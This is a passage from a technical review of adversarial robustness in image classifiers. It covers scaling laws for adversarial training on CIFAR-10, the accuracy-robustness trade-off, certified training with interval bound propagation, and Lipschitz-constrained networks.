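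They modelled the loss on attacked test images as

L = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^v / D^β + E(1 + FID)^u

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that remains however large both become. The loss combines the error on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked versions.

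Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula in two stages. They first found A, B, E, α and β from 40 runs (eight networks at five dataset sizes) on images from the best generator. They then held those values fixed and used three generators of varying quality to find u and v. The formula predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit. The values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, u = 0.16 and v = −0.28. Poor images raise the floor because u is positive, and they reduce the gain from extra data because v is negative.

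Because the exponents α and β are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training compute grows with the product of the number of parameters and the number of images, so halving both terms takes roughly 360 times the compute.

The law implied that the previous record holder was too large for the compute used to train it. With the same compute, a 79-million-parameter network trained on more images reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point higher than the old 267-million-parameter model. With more compute, a 366-million-parameter network trained on 500 million image samples reached 73.71%.

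A straight line fitted to the same runs gives accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 L, where L is the loss and accuracy is measured under a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy under this attack is usually about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. Applying both formulas to three cases gives the following results.

| Case | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.70 | about 74% |
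| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 0.56 | about 84% |
| Unlimited parameters and perfect images | 0.48 | about 90% |

In the first row, the network's limited size accounts for only 0.06 of the loss and the limited data for 0.08. The other 0.56 would remain at that image quality, however large the network and dataset became. Unlimited scaling with the same generator would therefore add about ten points, and perfect images would add about six more.

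Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data. Training their record model took a little over 10^21. Performing 10^30 operations would take 25,000 high-end AI chips about 3,000 years. By their formula, the best use of that compute would be to train a network of a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images, each 32 pixels square.

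The extrapolation spans nearly nine orders of magnitude, so it should be treated with some suspicion. A second formula, which treats data quality differently, gave a floor of 0.52 with perfect images, which converts to about 87% rather than 90%. Both formulas also describe only one family of convolutional networks and one training recipe. A better architecture or algorithm would change the constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues argue that progress has to come from such improvements.

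### Do the attacked images still fit their labels?

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network and had three members of their team classify them, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. If they had also correctly classified the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

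The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges named the correct class, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In some, the judges could not make out any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made a horse look like a dog, for example. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

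The human average of 90.46% is very close to the predicted plateau, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for both. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the other formula gives 87% and invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, not 10%. The human average also comes from only three colleagues, a very small sample. The attacks were aimed at the network, so the average does not measure how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them.

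Some benchmark images are unfair because the attack has changed what they show, so a network that scored 100% on this test would be misclassifying those images. This is true whatever their exact percentage, and it may matter more as models improve, because fooling a robust network requires changes that are meaningful to people.

### The gloomier estimate of 2023

A year earlier, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues had trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with different sizes, losses and numbers of attack steps for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and found that it grew as compute to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by 1.023, so 60% would become about 61.4%.

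If that exponent held everywhere, going from 60% to 74% would take something like a billion times the compute. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with, by a rough estimate, a few dozen times the compute of the largest runs of 2023. The main difference was probably data. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic images and put much of their extra compute into larger networks, more attack steps and repeated passes over the same images. In the later formula, the data term is about 0.31 with one million good images and 0.08 with 500 million, which corresponds to a difference of about 18 points of accuracy. This comparison is loose because the formula assumes that the network sees each image only once. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noticed that runs with synthetic data scaled much better than runs without it.

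They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. One published recipe had a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but their version, rebuilt from the paper and its code, reached only 59.92%. That gap is more than twice the gain their law predicts from ten times the compute, so unnoticed details of a training setup can easily hide the effect of scale.

### Does the CIFAR-10 limit apply to ImageNet?

In AdvXL's ImageNet runs, robust accuracy was still rising at the largest scale. But nobody has fitted a scaling law like Bartoldson and colleagues' to ImageNet, and AdvXL's runs are too few, and differ in too many ways at once, to show where robust accuracy will level off.

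AdvXL's 71.0% on ImageNet is not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%, so the similar figures don't show that the two datasets are about equally far from solved. An attacker on ImageNet may change each colour value only half as much, but the images are so much larger that the total change can be about 3.5 times as big in ℓ2. The attacker also has 999 wrong classes to aim for instead of nine, and the models start from different clean accuracies.

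The share of invalid images probably differs on ImageNet too. A change of 8/255 can blur away a horse that is 20 pixels tall in a CIFAR-10 image, but ImageNet photographs are larger and more detailed, and the perturbation budget is smaller. On the other hand, some ImageNet classes are dog breeds that differ only in small details. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks can also fool people on ImageNet pictures, but they leave measuring the effect on other benchmarks to future work. The 90% limit therefore applies to CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and we can't assume it holds for ImageNet.

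### Why robustness needs so much data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect the amount of training data to matter. They noticed that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so it failed to generalise mainly under attack.

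To explain this, they studied a simple problem with two classes. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, equal to a fixed list θ for one class and −θ for the other, plus random noise. The entries of θ are around 1 in size, and the noise is much larger, around d^(1/4). A single training example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy, because the classifier can use that example as its weights and the noise mostly cancels out over many coordinates.

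Under an ℓ∞ attack the noise no longer cancels, because the attacker can push every coordinate in whichever direction hurts. The damage is ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. With one training example, that sum is about d · d^(1/4), while the signal separating the classes is about d. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by √n, so the signal wins only if

ε · d^(5/4) / √n < d, or n > ε²√d

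up to constant factors. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. For a fixed budget, a robust classifier thus needs about √d times as many examples as an accurate one, and √d is about 388 for a standard ImageNet picture.

Real photographs differ from the two clouds of random noise in the first model, and how many extra training examples robustness requires depends heavily on how the data is distributed. In a second model, where every value is either +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues showed that rounding each input value removes the need for extra examples. This may be why robustness came early on MNIST, a dataset of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits. Still, the theory fits later results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the biggest gains came with large increases in data.

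### Must robustness cost accuracy?

In Schmidt and colleagues' model, enough data gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Others suspect that no amount of data would achieve both. At present, robust models have lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* compares 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design, and finds that the robust models are 8.5 points less accurate on average. Only one is more accurate than its counterpart, by 0.39 points. Many of the ordinary networks used older training recipes, so the true gap is probably larger.

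*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. It constructs a problem in which the label is +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature help predict it. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and is too large for a small attack to flip. The *d* other features are each almost pure noise, with a mean shifted very slightly, by η, towards the label. Averaging enough of them gives more than 99% accuracy.

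An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η reverses the lean, so that the average now points to the wrong label with the same reliability. With *d* = 10,000, η need only be 0.03, which is tiny beside noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses the weak features is very accurate and very fragile, while one that ignores them has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

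robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. For p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% robust, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. More data doesn't help, because the conflict lies in the problem itself.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are not like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets. The closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212 apart, or 54 brightness steps out of 255, compared with an attack budget of 8 steps. In a subset of ImageNet classes, the smallest distance was 0.180 after they excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images.

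They then proved that a perfect robust classifier always exists when classes are separated. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. An unaltered image scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A change of size r can raise the first score to at most 1 and lower the others to no less than 1, so a change smaller than r cannot alter the answer.

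On this view, the accuracy cost comes from poor training methods. Yang and colleagues found, as Schmidt and colleagues had before them, that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks did far better on training images than on test images. Dropout, a standard remedy for this gap, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It raised one method's robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% without lowering its clean accuracy, but clean accuracy was still 84.69%, against 93.81% for the ordinary network.

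One weakness of the proof as an argument about real classifiers is that it assumes a list of every possible image of every class, which nobody has. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) develops this objection with a "No Free Robustness" theorem, which shows that even when a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, there is no guarantee that anyone can learn a robust one.

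The gap between categories may also be narrow even when the measured distances between a dataset's photographs are large. One very different colour value is enough to put two images far apart in ℓ∞, so almost any two photographs are far apart, including two of the same dog. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images suggest that the gap between categories is sometimes narrow, because an attack of 8/255 turned some CIFAR-10 pictures into convincing members of another class.

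It is still unclear whether image classifiers must lose clean accuracy to gain robustness. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which clean and robust accuracy provably conflict, but nobody has shown how much they conflict in photographs. In AdvXL's runs, both rose together as the data grew, which favours Yang and colleagues' view, but the largest model was still less accurate on clean images than a normally trained network of its size.

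### Scale without adversarial training

The largest vision models in use had no adversarial training, so it matters whether size and data alone make them robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 such models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test pictures in six ways, including random colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the picture, added objects, and common corruptions such as blur. They then counted how many of each model's correct answers became wrong.

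This failure rate fell by 3.16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.39 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But larger models usually have more training data, so each figure includes some of the effect of the other factor. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of size was almost the same, at 12.53 points, but the effect of data dropped to 0.46. Careful selection of data seemed to matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images and failed on 10.3% of test images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it.

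Every model was tested on the same altered pictures, and nobody searched for the change that would hurt a particular model most. So despite the title, none of these tests measures resistance to an attacker in RobustBench's sense. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

Under attacks of that kind, the older evidence suggests the opposite. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinarily trained ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones needed smaller changes to fool them. Large models trained on web data have the same weakness. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli adjusted random noise until CLIP matched it strongly to a caption. The resulting images for "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with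 about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave much the same result. Salvatore and colleagues argue that every real photograph has such images close by, because these images fill nearly the whole space of possible pictures.

Scale alone therefore seems to help against accidental or generic changes, but there is no good evidence that it helps against an attacker who can compute gradients.

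### Do robust models see the same categories as people?

Salvatore and colleagues repeated their measurement on 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks accepted images that varied in fewer directions, but even the most robust accepted images that varied in far more directions than real photographs do. A network can thus resist small changes to a photograph and still accept a vast range of images that no person would put in the same class.

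Reznik and colleagues tested this in their November 2026 study. They generated 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet models gave conflicting labels, such as "lion" and "garbage truck", and ten people chose between the two labels for each picture. People agreed with each model about half the time. The search for these pictures used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

The four models' scores were bound to average about 50% whatever people chose, because the two models being compared always disagreed and people had to side with one of them. The evidence against the models is that none of them came out ahead. When Reznik and colleagues simulated a model that shared the human category boundaries, it scored at least 85%. In the actual experiment, all four models stayed close to 50%, even on pictures that all ten judges had labelled the same way.

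Images designed to make other models disagree give a fairer idea of how often the four models usually agree with people. On those images, the four models matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust models averaged 67.3% agreement with people over the full set, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

These results don't undermine the models' ℓ∞ scores, because adversarial training at 4/255 constrains a model's answers only within that distance of a photograph, and the generated pictures were not limited to that distance. A model with perfect robust accuracy could still have scored 50%. The study also does not show whether adversarial training makes models classify images more like people do, since it included no ordinarily trained models for comparison. But among the 17 additional models, those with higher robust accuracy matched people's answers no more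 often than the rest, so there is little reason to expect that a higher benchmark score alone will produce human-like categories.

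## Can interval bound propagation certify large networks?

Unlike adversarial training, interval bound propagation (IBP) can guarantee robustness. It does this by calculating bounds on how far any change to the image within the budget could move the network's scores. The calculation takes little compute even for a large network. But the bounds are useless unless developers train the network to keep them narrow, and nobody appears to have done that at production size.

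### How interval bounds work

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the allowed colour values form a box centred on the original image, μ, with a radius, r, of ε in every direction. IBP passes this box through the network one layer at a time, computing at each layer a new box that contains every output the layer could produce from the previous box.

In a linear layer, z = Wx + b, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. (Convolutions are linear layers too.) To raise one output as far as possible, an attacker moves each input up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. Each input then adds its radius times the size of its weight, so

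μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. The other common layer, ReLU, replaces negative values with 0. Its output never falls when its input rises, so only the endpoints matter, and a range [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods of certified training.

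The certificate comes from the margins, the differences between the correct class's score and each of the others. The last layer is linear, so the margin over wrong class i is linear as well, with weights w_y − w_i. If μ and r describe the box that enters the last layer, the lowest possible margin is

m_i = (w_y − w_i)·μ + b_y − b_i − |w_y − w_i|·r

If m_i is above 0 for every wrong class, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

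Training uses the same bounds. The usual classification loss depends only on the margins, and developers replace each margin with its lower bound:

L_IBP = log( 1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−m_i) )

No attack within the budget can push the true loss above this value. PGD training has the opposite weakness, because its attack may miss the worst change and so underestimate the worst-case loss. IBP training also takes less compute. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, say it needs about twice as much per batch as ordinary training, whereas PGD adds a full pass for every attack step. Developers usually start with ε at 0 and raise it slowly, because training is unstable if the full budget applies from the start.

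### Why the bounds are loose

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], and its margin is

0.3 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is at most 0.2, so the margin is never below 0.1 and the network is robust.

IBP can't prove it. Both differences have centre 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so their range is [−0.2, 0.2], and after the ReLU it is [0, 0.2]. Subtracting two terms of up to 0.2 each gives a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The output could reach that value only if x₁ were larger than x₂ and x₂ were larger than x₁ at the same time. IBP includes it because a box gives each unit a separate range and can't represent the fact that two units cannot both be high.

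The errors compound with depth. For example, a layer that turns two values, a and b, into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 gives back a and b exactly when applied twice. But interval bound propagation multiplies the interval radius by √2 each time, so the ranges are twice as wide as they should be after two layers and 1,024 times as wide after 20.

Interval bounds loosen more at each layer when the network is wider. If a layer has n units and weights of ±1/√n, arranged to preserve the length of its input, the interval radius grows by a factor of √n. With 64 units, the radius grows by a factor of 8 per layer, or 32,768 over five layers. The true change to any unit cannot exceed 8 times the original radius, because the layers preserve the perturbation's ℓ2 length. Real networks have ReLUs and less regular weights, but the radius still grows exponentially with depth, as Mao and colleagues note. Researchers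 call this the wrapping effect because each layer wraps a tilted shape in a new upright box.

### What training against the bounds does to a network

A network trained with IBP learns to have narrow intervals, which is a stricter requirement than being robust. If both ReLU terms in the example above are multiplied by a constant c, the network is robust for any c below 1.5, but IBP can certify it only if c is below 0.75. Training against the bound would limit the network to half the sensitivity to the difference between x₁ and x₂ that robustness allows. This is a real loss because networks detect edges from differences between neighbouring values.

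Switching units off also narrows the intervals. A ReLU whose input range lies entirely below 0 always outputs 0, so it adds no uncertainty, but it also passes on no information about the image. In the IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 2/255, at most 1.26% of units could switch between on and off within the budget. On CIFAR-10 at larger budgets, none of the certified training methods they tested kept more units active.

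Existing theory does not determine how much accuracy a network must lose to be certifiable with interval bounds. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) summarizes proofs that networks with interval certificates can in principle approximate any function, along with other proofs that there are fundamental limits on what interval analysis can certify. Neither result establishes whether training will find a good network.

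### Attempts to scale certified training

The earliest methods used tighter bounds than intervals. A linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between straight lines, so bounds on later layers can still reflect how units are related. For z in [−0.2, 0.2], ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1. The example's two terms are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so when their bounds are added, the 0.5z parts cancel and the sum is at most 0.2. This gives the exact minimum margin of 0.1.

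Such bounds take a lot of computation because the calculation has to trace each unit back through all the earlier layers. In 2018 Wong, Schmidt and colleagues used random projections to estimate the bounds with less computation, which let them train residual networks on CIFAR-10. They certified about 22% of test images against perturbations of up to 8/255.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues showed the same year that plain intervals gave better results, although the bounds are much looser. Tighter bounds still often lead to worse networks. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which becomes less smooth and can jump when the parameters change slightly, so it is harder to lower with gradient descent.

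CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines intervals for the hidden layers with a linear relaxation for the final scores. The original version needed more computation as the number of classes grew, because each wrong class needed its own bound. Xu and colleagues removed this dependence later in 2020 by bounding the loss directly. Their automatic perturbation analysis also derives linear bounds for almost any network design without hand-written rules. This work made it practical to train on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, and on a version of ImageNet shrunk to the same size.

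More recent methods deliberately train with a loss that is not a true upper bound, and leave the proof to a separate verifier afterwards. SABR (2023) first runs a PGD attack and then applies IBP to a small box around the adversarial example it finds. MTL-IBP (2024) mixes the two losses:

L = (1 − α) L_PGD + α L_IBP

SABR and MTL-IBP each have a setting that controls how much the intervals constrain the network, and larger perturbation budgets require a stronger constraint. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues got their best results with a SABR box one tenth of the full size and with α = 0.01, which makes MTL-IBP almost entirely adversarial training. At 8/255, they needed a box 0.7 times the full size and α = 0.5.

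### Results under equal conditions

Papers on certified training used to compare new methods with results copied from older papers, which had used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the methods in one library, fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) and retuned each method. They used CNN7, a network with seven convolutional and linear layers and more than 10 million parameters. The last column for each dataset gives accuracy under attack.

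| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Under attack | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% | – | – | 47.96% | – | – |
| PGD | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% | 46.78% | about 0% | 33.16% |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% | 26.77% | 19.82% | 19.84% |
| CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 32.77% | 28.44% | 22.14% | 22.31% |
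| SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% | 30.58% | 20.96% | 21.16% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% | 35.97% | 27.73% | 28.49% |

At 8/255, the newer MTL-IBP beats plain IBP by 0.13 points in certified accuracy, which is less than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. Its clean accuracy is almost six points higher. On TinyImageNet, where the budget is only 1/255, MTL-IBP is clearly better on both measures.

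A guarantee for about 35% of CIFAR-10 images is also far below what adversarial training appears to achieve with larger networks. The best model on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy. On the same CNN7, PGD training gives 35.93% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the certified methods, but its clean accuracy is 24 points above MTL-IBP's.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched far more settings, with 300 training runs per method on each benchmark. They kept every network that no other beat on both clean and certified accuracy, rather than choosing one winner. They found better combinations of the two than earlier papers had at small perturbation budgets, but concluded that progress at larger budgets had stalled. Published results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 support this. Certified accuracy was 34.97% for IBP in 2021,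 35.13% for SABR in 2023 and 35.44% for MTL-IBP in 2024. A 2026 network listed by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reached 35.49%, with a higher clean accuracy of 57.19%.

Even these modest figures are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them using separate images, the CIFAR-10 results were worse for every method they compared.

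De Palma and colleagues reported roughly 20% clean and 12% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using images shrunk to 64×64 pixels and a perturbation budget of 1/255. These images have about a twelfth as many pixels as standard ImageNet inputs, and the budget is a quarter of the usual one. Even at this reduced scale, the clean accuracy is too low for a production service.

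### Do larger networks and more data help?

Making CNN7 wider has had mixed results. On TinyImageNet, the wider version that Ladner and colleagues list has 28.35% certified accuracy, compared with 27.81% for the standard one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the wider version is slightly worse, at 34.60% compared with 35.49%.

At 2/255, the wider network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the standard network. This gap may be due to the verifier, which timed out on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the standard one. If the networks were in fact robust on all of those images, the wider one would be ahead, 74.6% to 72.6%. A larger network can therefore be more robust but have a lower certified accuracy, because its robustness is harder to prove.

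More data gave adversarial training its largest gains, so Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, tried adding up to 10 million diffusion-generated CIFAR-10 images to certified training. They mostly used networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound rather than IBP. Certified accuracy rose by up to 5.28 points, and the best of these networks reached 41.78% at 8/255, well above anything in the table. However, gains nearly stopped at about one million images, whatever the size of the network. In earlier work on adversarial training, going from one million to 100 million generated images still added about 2.5 points.

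Altstidl and colleagues suggest that extra data helps certified networks only until they do as well on test images as on training images, which takes relatively little data. After that, improvement has to come from better algorithms or larger models.

They also tested MTL-IBP. As they added generated images, its certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from about 35% to 0%, while its clean accuracy rose from 54% to 95%. They concluded that the method cannot benefit from generated data. But 95% is higher than the clean accuracy of the ordinarily trained CNN7 in Mao and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that the interval loss had stopped constraining the network. The training schedule may not have suited the larger dataset, and some of the verification runs were incomplete, so it remains open whether IBP-based training can use more data.

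### Can a better verifier make up for loose bounds?

Developers can use a complete verifier instead of intervals for the final proof. Given enough time, it either proves that a network is robust around an image or finds a counterexample. The leading tools use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases whenever the bounds are too loose. In the worked example, the cases are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂. In each case, one ReLU outputs 0 and the other at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.1.

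The newer training methods depend on such verifiers. Mao and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in three ways:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified with intervals | Certified with CROWN-IBP bounds | Certified with branch and bound | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
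| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The MTL-IBP network is the best of the three, but intervals can certify almost none of its answers. Branch and bound took 75 hours to check it on one graphics card, or about 27 seconds per test image, compared with 10 hours for training. A service that wanted a guarantee for each new upload would have to run this check every time, since a high certified accuracy on test images doesn't certify the answer for a new image.

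The difficulty grows quickly with the number of units that can switch on or off within the budget. The verifier may have to consider each unit both on and off, so 30 such units can create about a billion cases. Verifiers rule out most cases early, but far too many can still remain. For the PGD-trained networks in the first table, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

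In 2026, verification tools still could not settle every case, even on networks trained to be easy to certify. One benchmark in that year's VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, came from six CNN7-type networks that Kaulen had trained this way. α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the competition, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen then chose 60 images of varying difficulty for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. The best tool solved 38 of the 60, and the next best solved 33.

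Giving verifiers more time does not help much. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the set of best networks stayed the same. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify instead of letting verifiers run longer.

A perfect verifier would barely raise the certified accuracy of the certified networks at 8/255. MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy of 35.41%, and attacks show that its true robust accuracy is at most 36.02%. Almost all of the remaining loss therefore comes from the constraints that made the proof possible. For the PGD-trained network, a perfect verifier might add up to 36 points, but current tools can't find the proofs.

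Transformers are even harder to certify. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas ViT-B, the smallest model in the AdvXL experiments, has 12 layers. At a perturbation size of 1/255, α,β-CROWN verified 123 of 200 test cases. Another tool reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark has few known counterexamples that could expose a faulty proof. The 123 out of 200 is not a certified accuracy, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed the images that a simple method could already verify.

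### Full-resolution ImageNet

VNN-COMP includes one full-size ImageNet classifier, VGG-16, an older convolutional network with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in this benchmark, and three other tools proved at least 15. Verification software can therefore handle a network of this size.

These proofs are much weaker than the certified accuracies reported for CIFAR-10. Each proof covers one chosen image, and the allowed changes range from a single pixel to the whole image. The benchmark's description doesn't give the magnitude of the changes, so they can't be compared with the usual budget of 4/255. Eighteen images are also far too few to estimate how often the network is robust.

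No one appears to have reported certified accuracy on full-resolution ImageNet using IBP or its descendants. Kaulen and colleagues' 2026 comparison still goes no further than TinyImageNet. The main difficulty is training a network that recognises 1,000 classes while keeping its intervals narrow, or at least leaving a verifier few cases to split. Computing the intervals is easy, since it takes only about two forward passes for a network of any size. At 64×64 pixels and a quarter of the usual perturbation budget, the best methods already lose most of their clean accuracy. Full-size images would give the attacker twelve times as many values to change and would normally need a deeper network.

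## Can networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant be scaled up?

Developers of networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant limit how strongly each layer can amplify a change to its input. The network's ordinary output then contains everything needed to certify that an answer is robust, without the slow verifier that the best IBP-based networks need. In January 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used this approach to train an ImageNet classifier with 2 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest adversarially trained model.

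### From a margin to a certified radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores that a network gives to an image x. The network is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if, for any two images x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

In a 1-Lipschitz network, a change to the image of ℓ2 length r therefore moves the list of scores by at most r.

Suppose that such a network's highest score is 0.9 above the second highest. The attacker has to close this gap, and the cheapest way is to lower the winner by 0.45 and raise the runner-up by 0.45. This moves the scores by √(0.45² + 0.45²) = 0.9/√2, or about 0.64, so the change to the image must be at least that long. In general, the difference between two scores changes at most √2 · L times as fast as the input, which gives

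certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The calculation takes one forward pass and works for any image, including a new upload. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that the certificate shows only that an answer is stable. A confidently wrong network gets a certificate for its wrong answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) proposes also using Lipschitz margins to help detect attacks on existing classifiers.

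A large margin is little evidence of robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a change of ℓ2 length 0.07 reduces it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only about 0.34 on the same image, but its certified radius is 0.24.

A small L doesn't help by itself either. Dividing all of a network's scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions, but also divides the margins by L. Training therefore has to reward large margins, which lowers accuracy. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes two 1-Lipschitz ImageNet networks with 53 million parameters and similar designs but different loss settings. The one tuned for accuracy has 68.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at a radius of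 36/255. The one tuned for robustness has 42.1% clean accuracy and 26.3% certified accuracy at the same radius.

### Why multiplying layer bounds usually fails

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard. An easy substitute is the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. ReLU and most other activation functions have a constant of 1.

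The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far higher than the network's true constant, because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the pair returns its input unchanged, so its true constant is 1. Ten such pairs still return the input unchanged, but the product is about a million, which makes every certified radius about a million times too small.

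Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so all its singular values are 1. A chain of such layers also preserves length, so the bound of 1 is exact. The ReLU activation function can still shrink small changes, because it erases differences between negative values. Developers usually replace it with MinMax, which sorts each pair of values and preserves the size of small changes.

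### Why orthogonality has been expensive

An ordinary training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weight matrix, and the updated matrix is generally no longer orthogonal. A penalty for departures from orthogonality keeps the matrix only approximately orthogonal. Most exact methods therefore train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every step, using a matrix inverse, a square root or a long series. The backward pass also has to go through this conversion.

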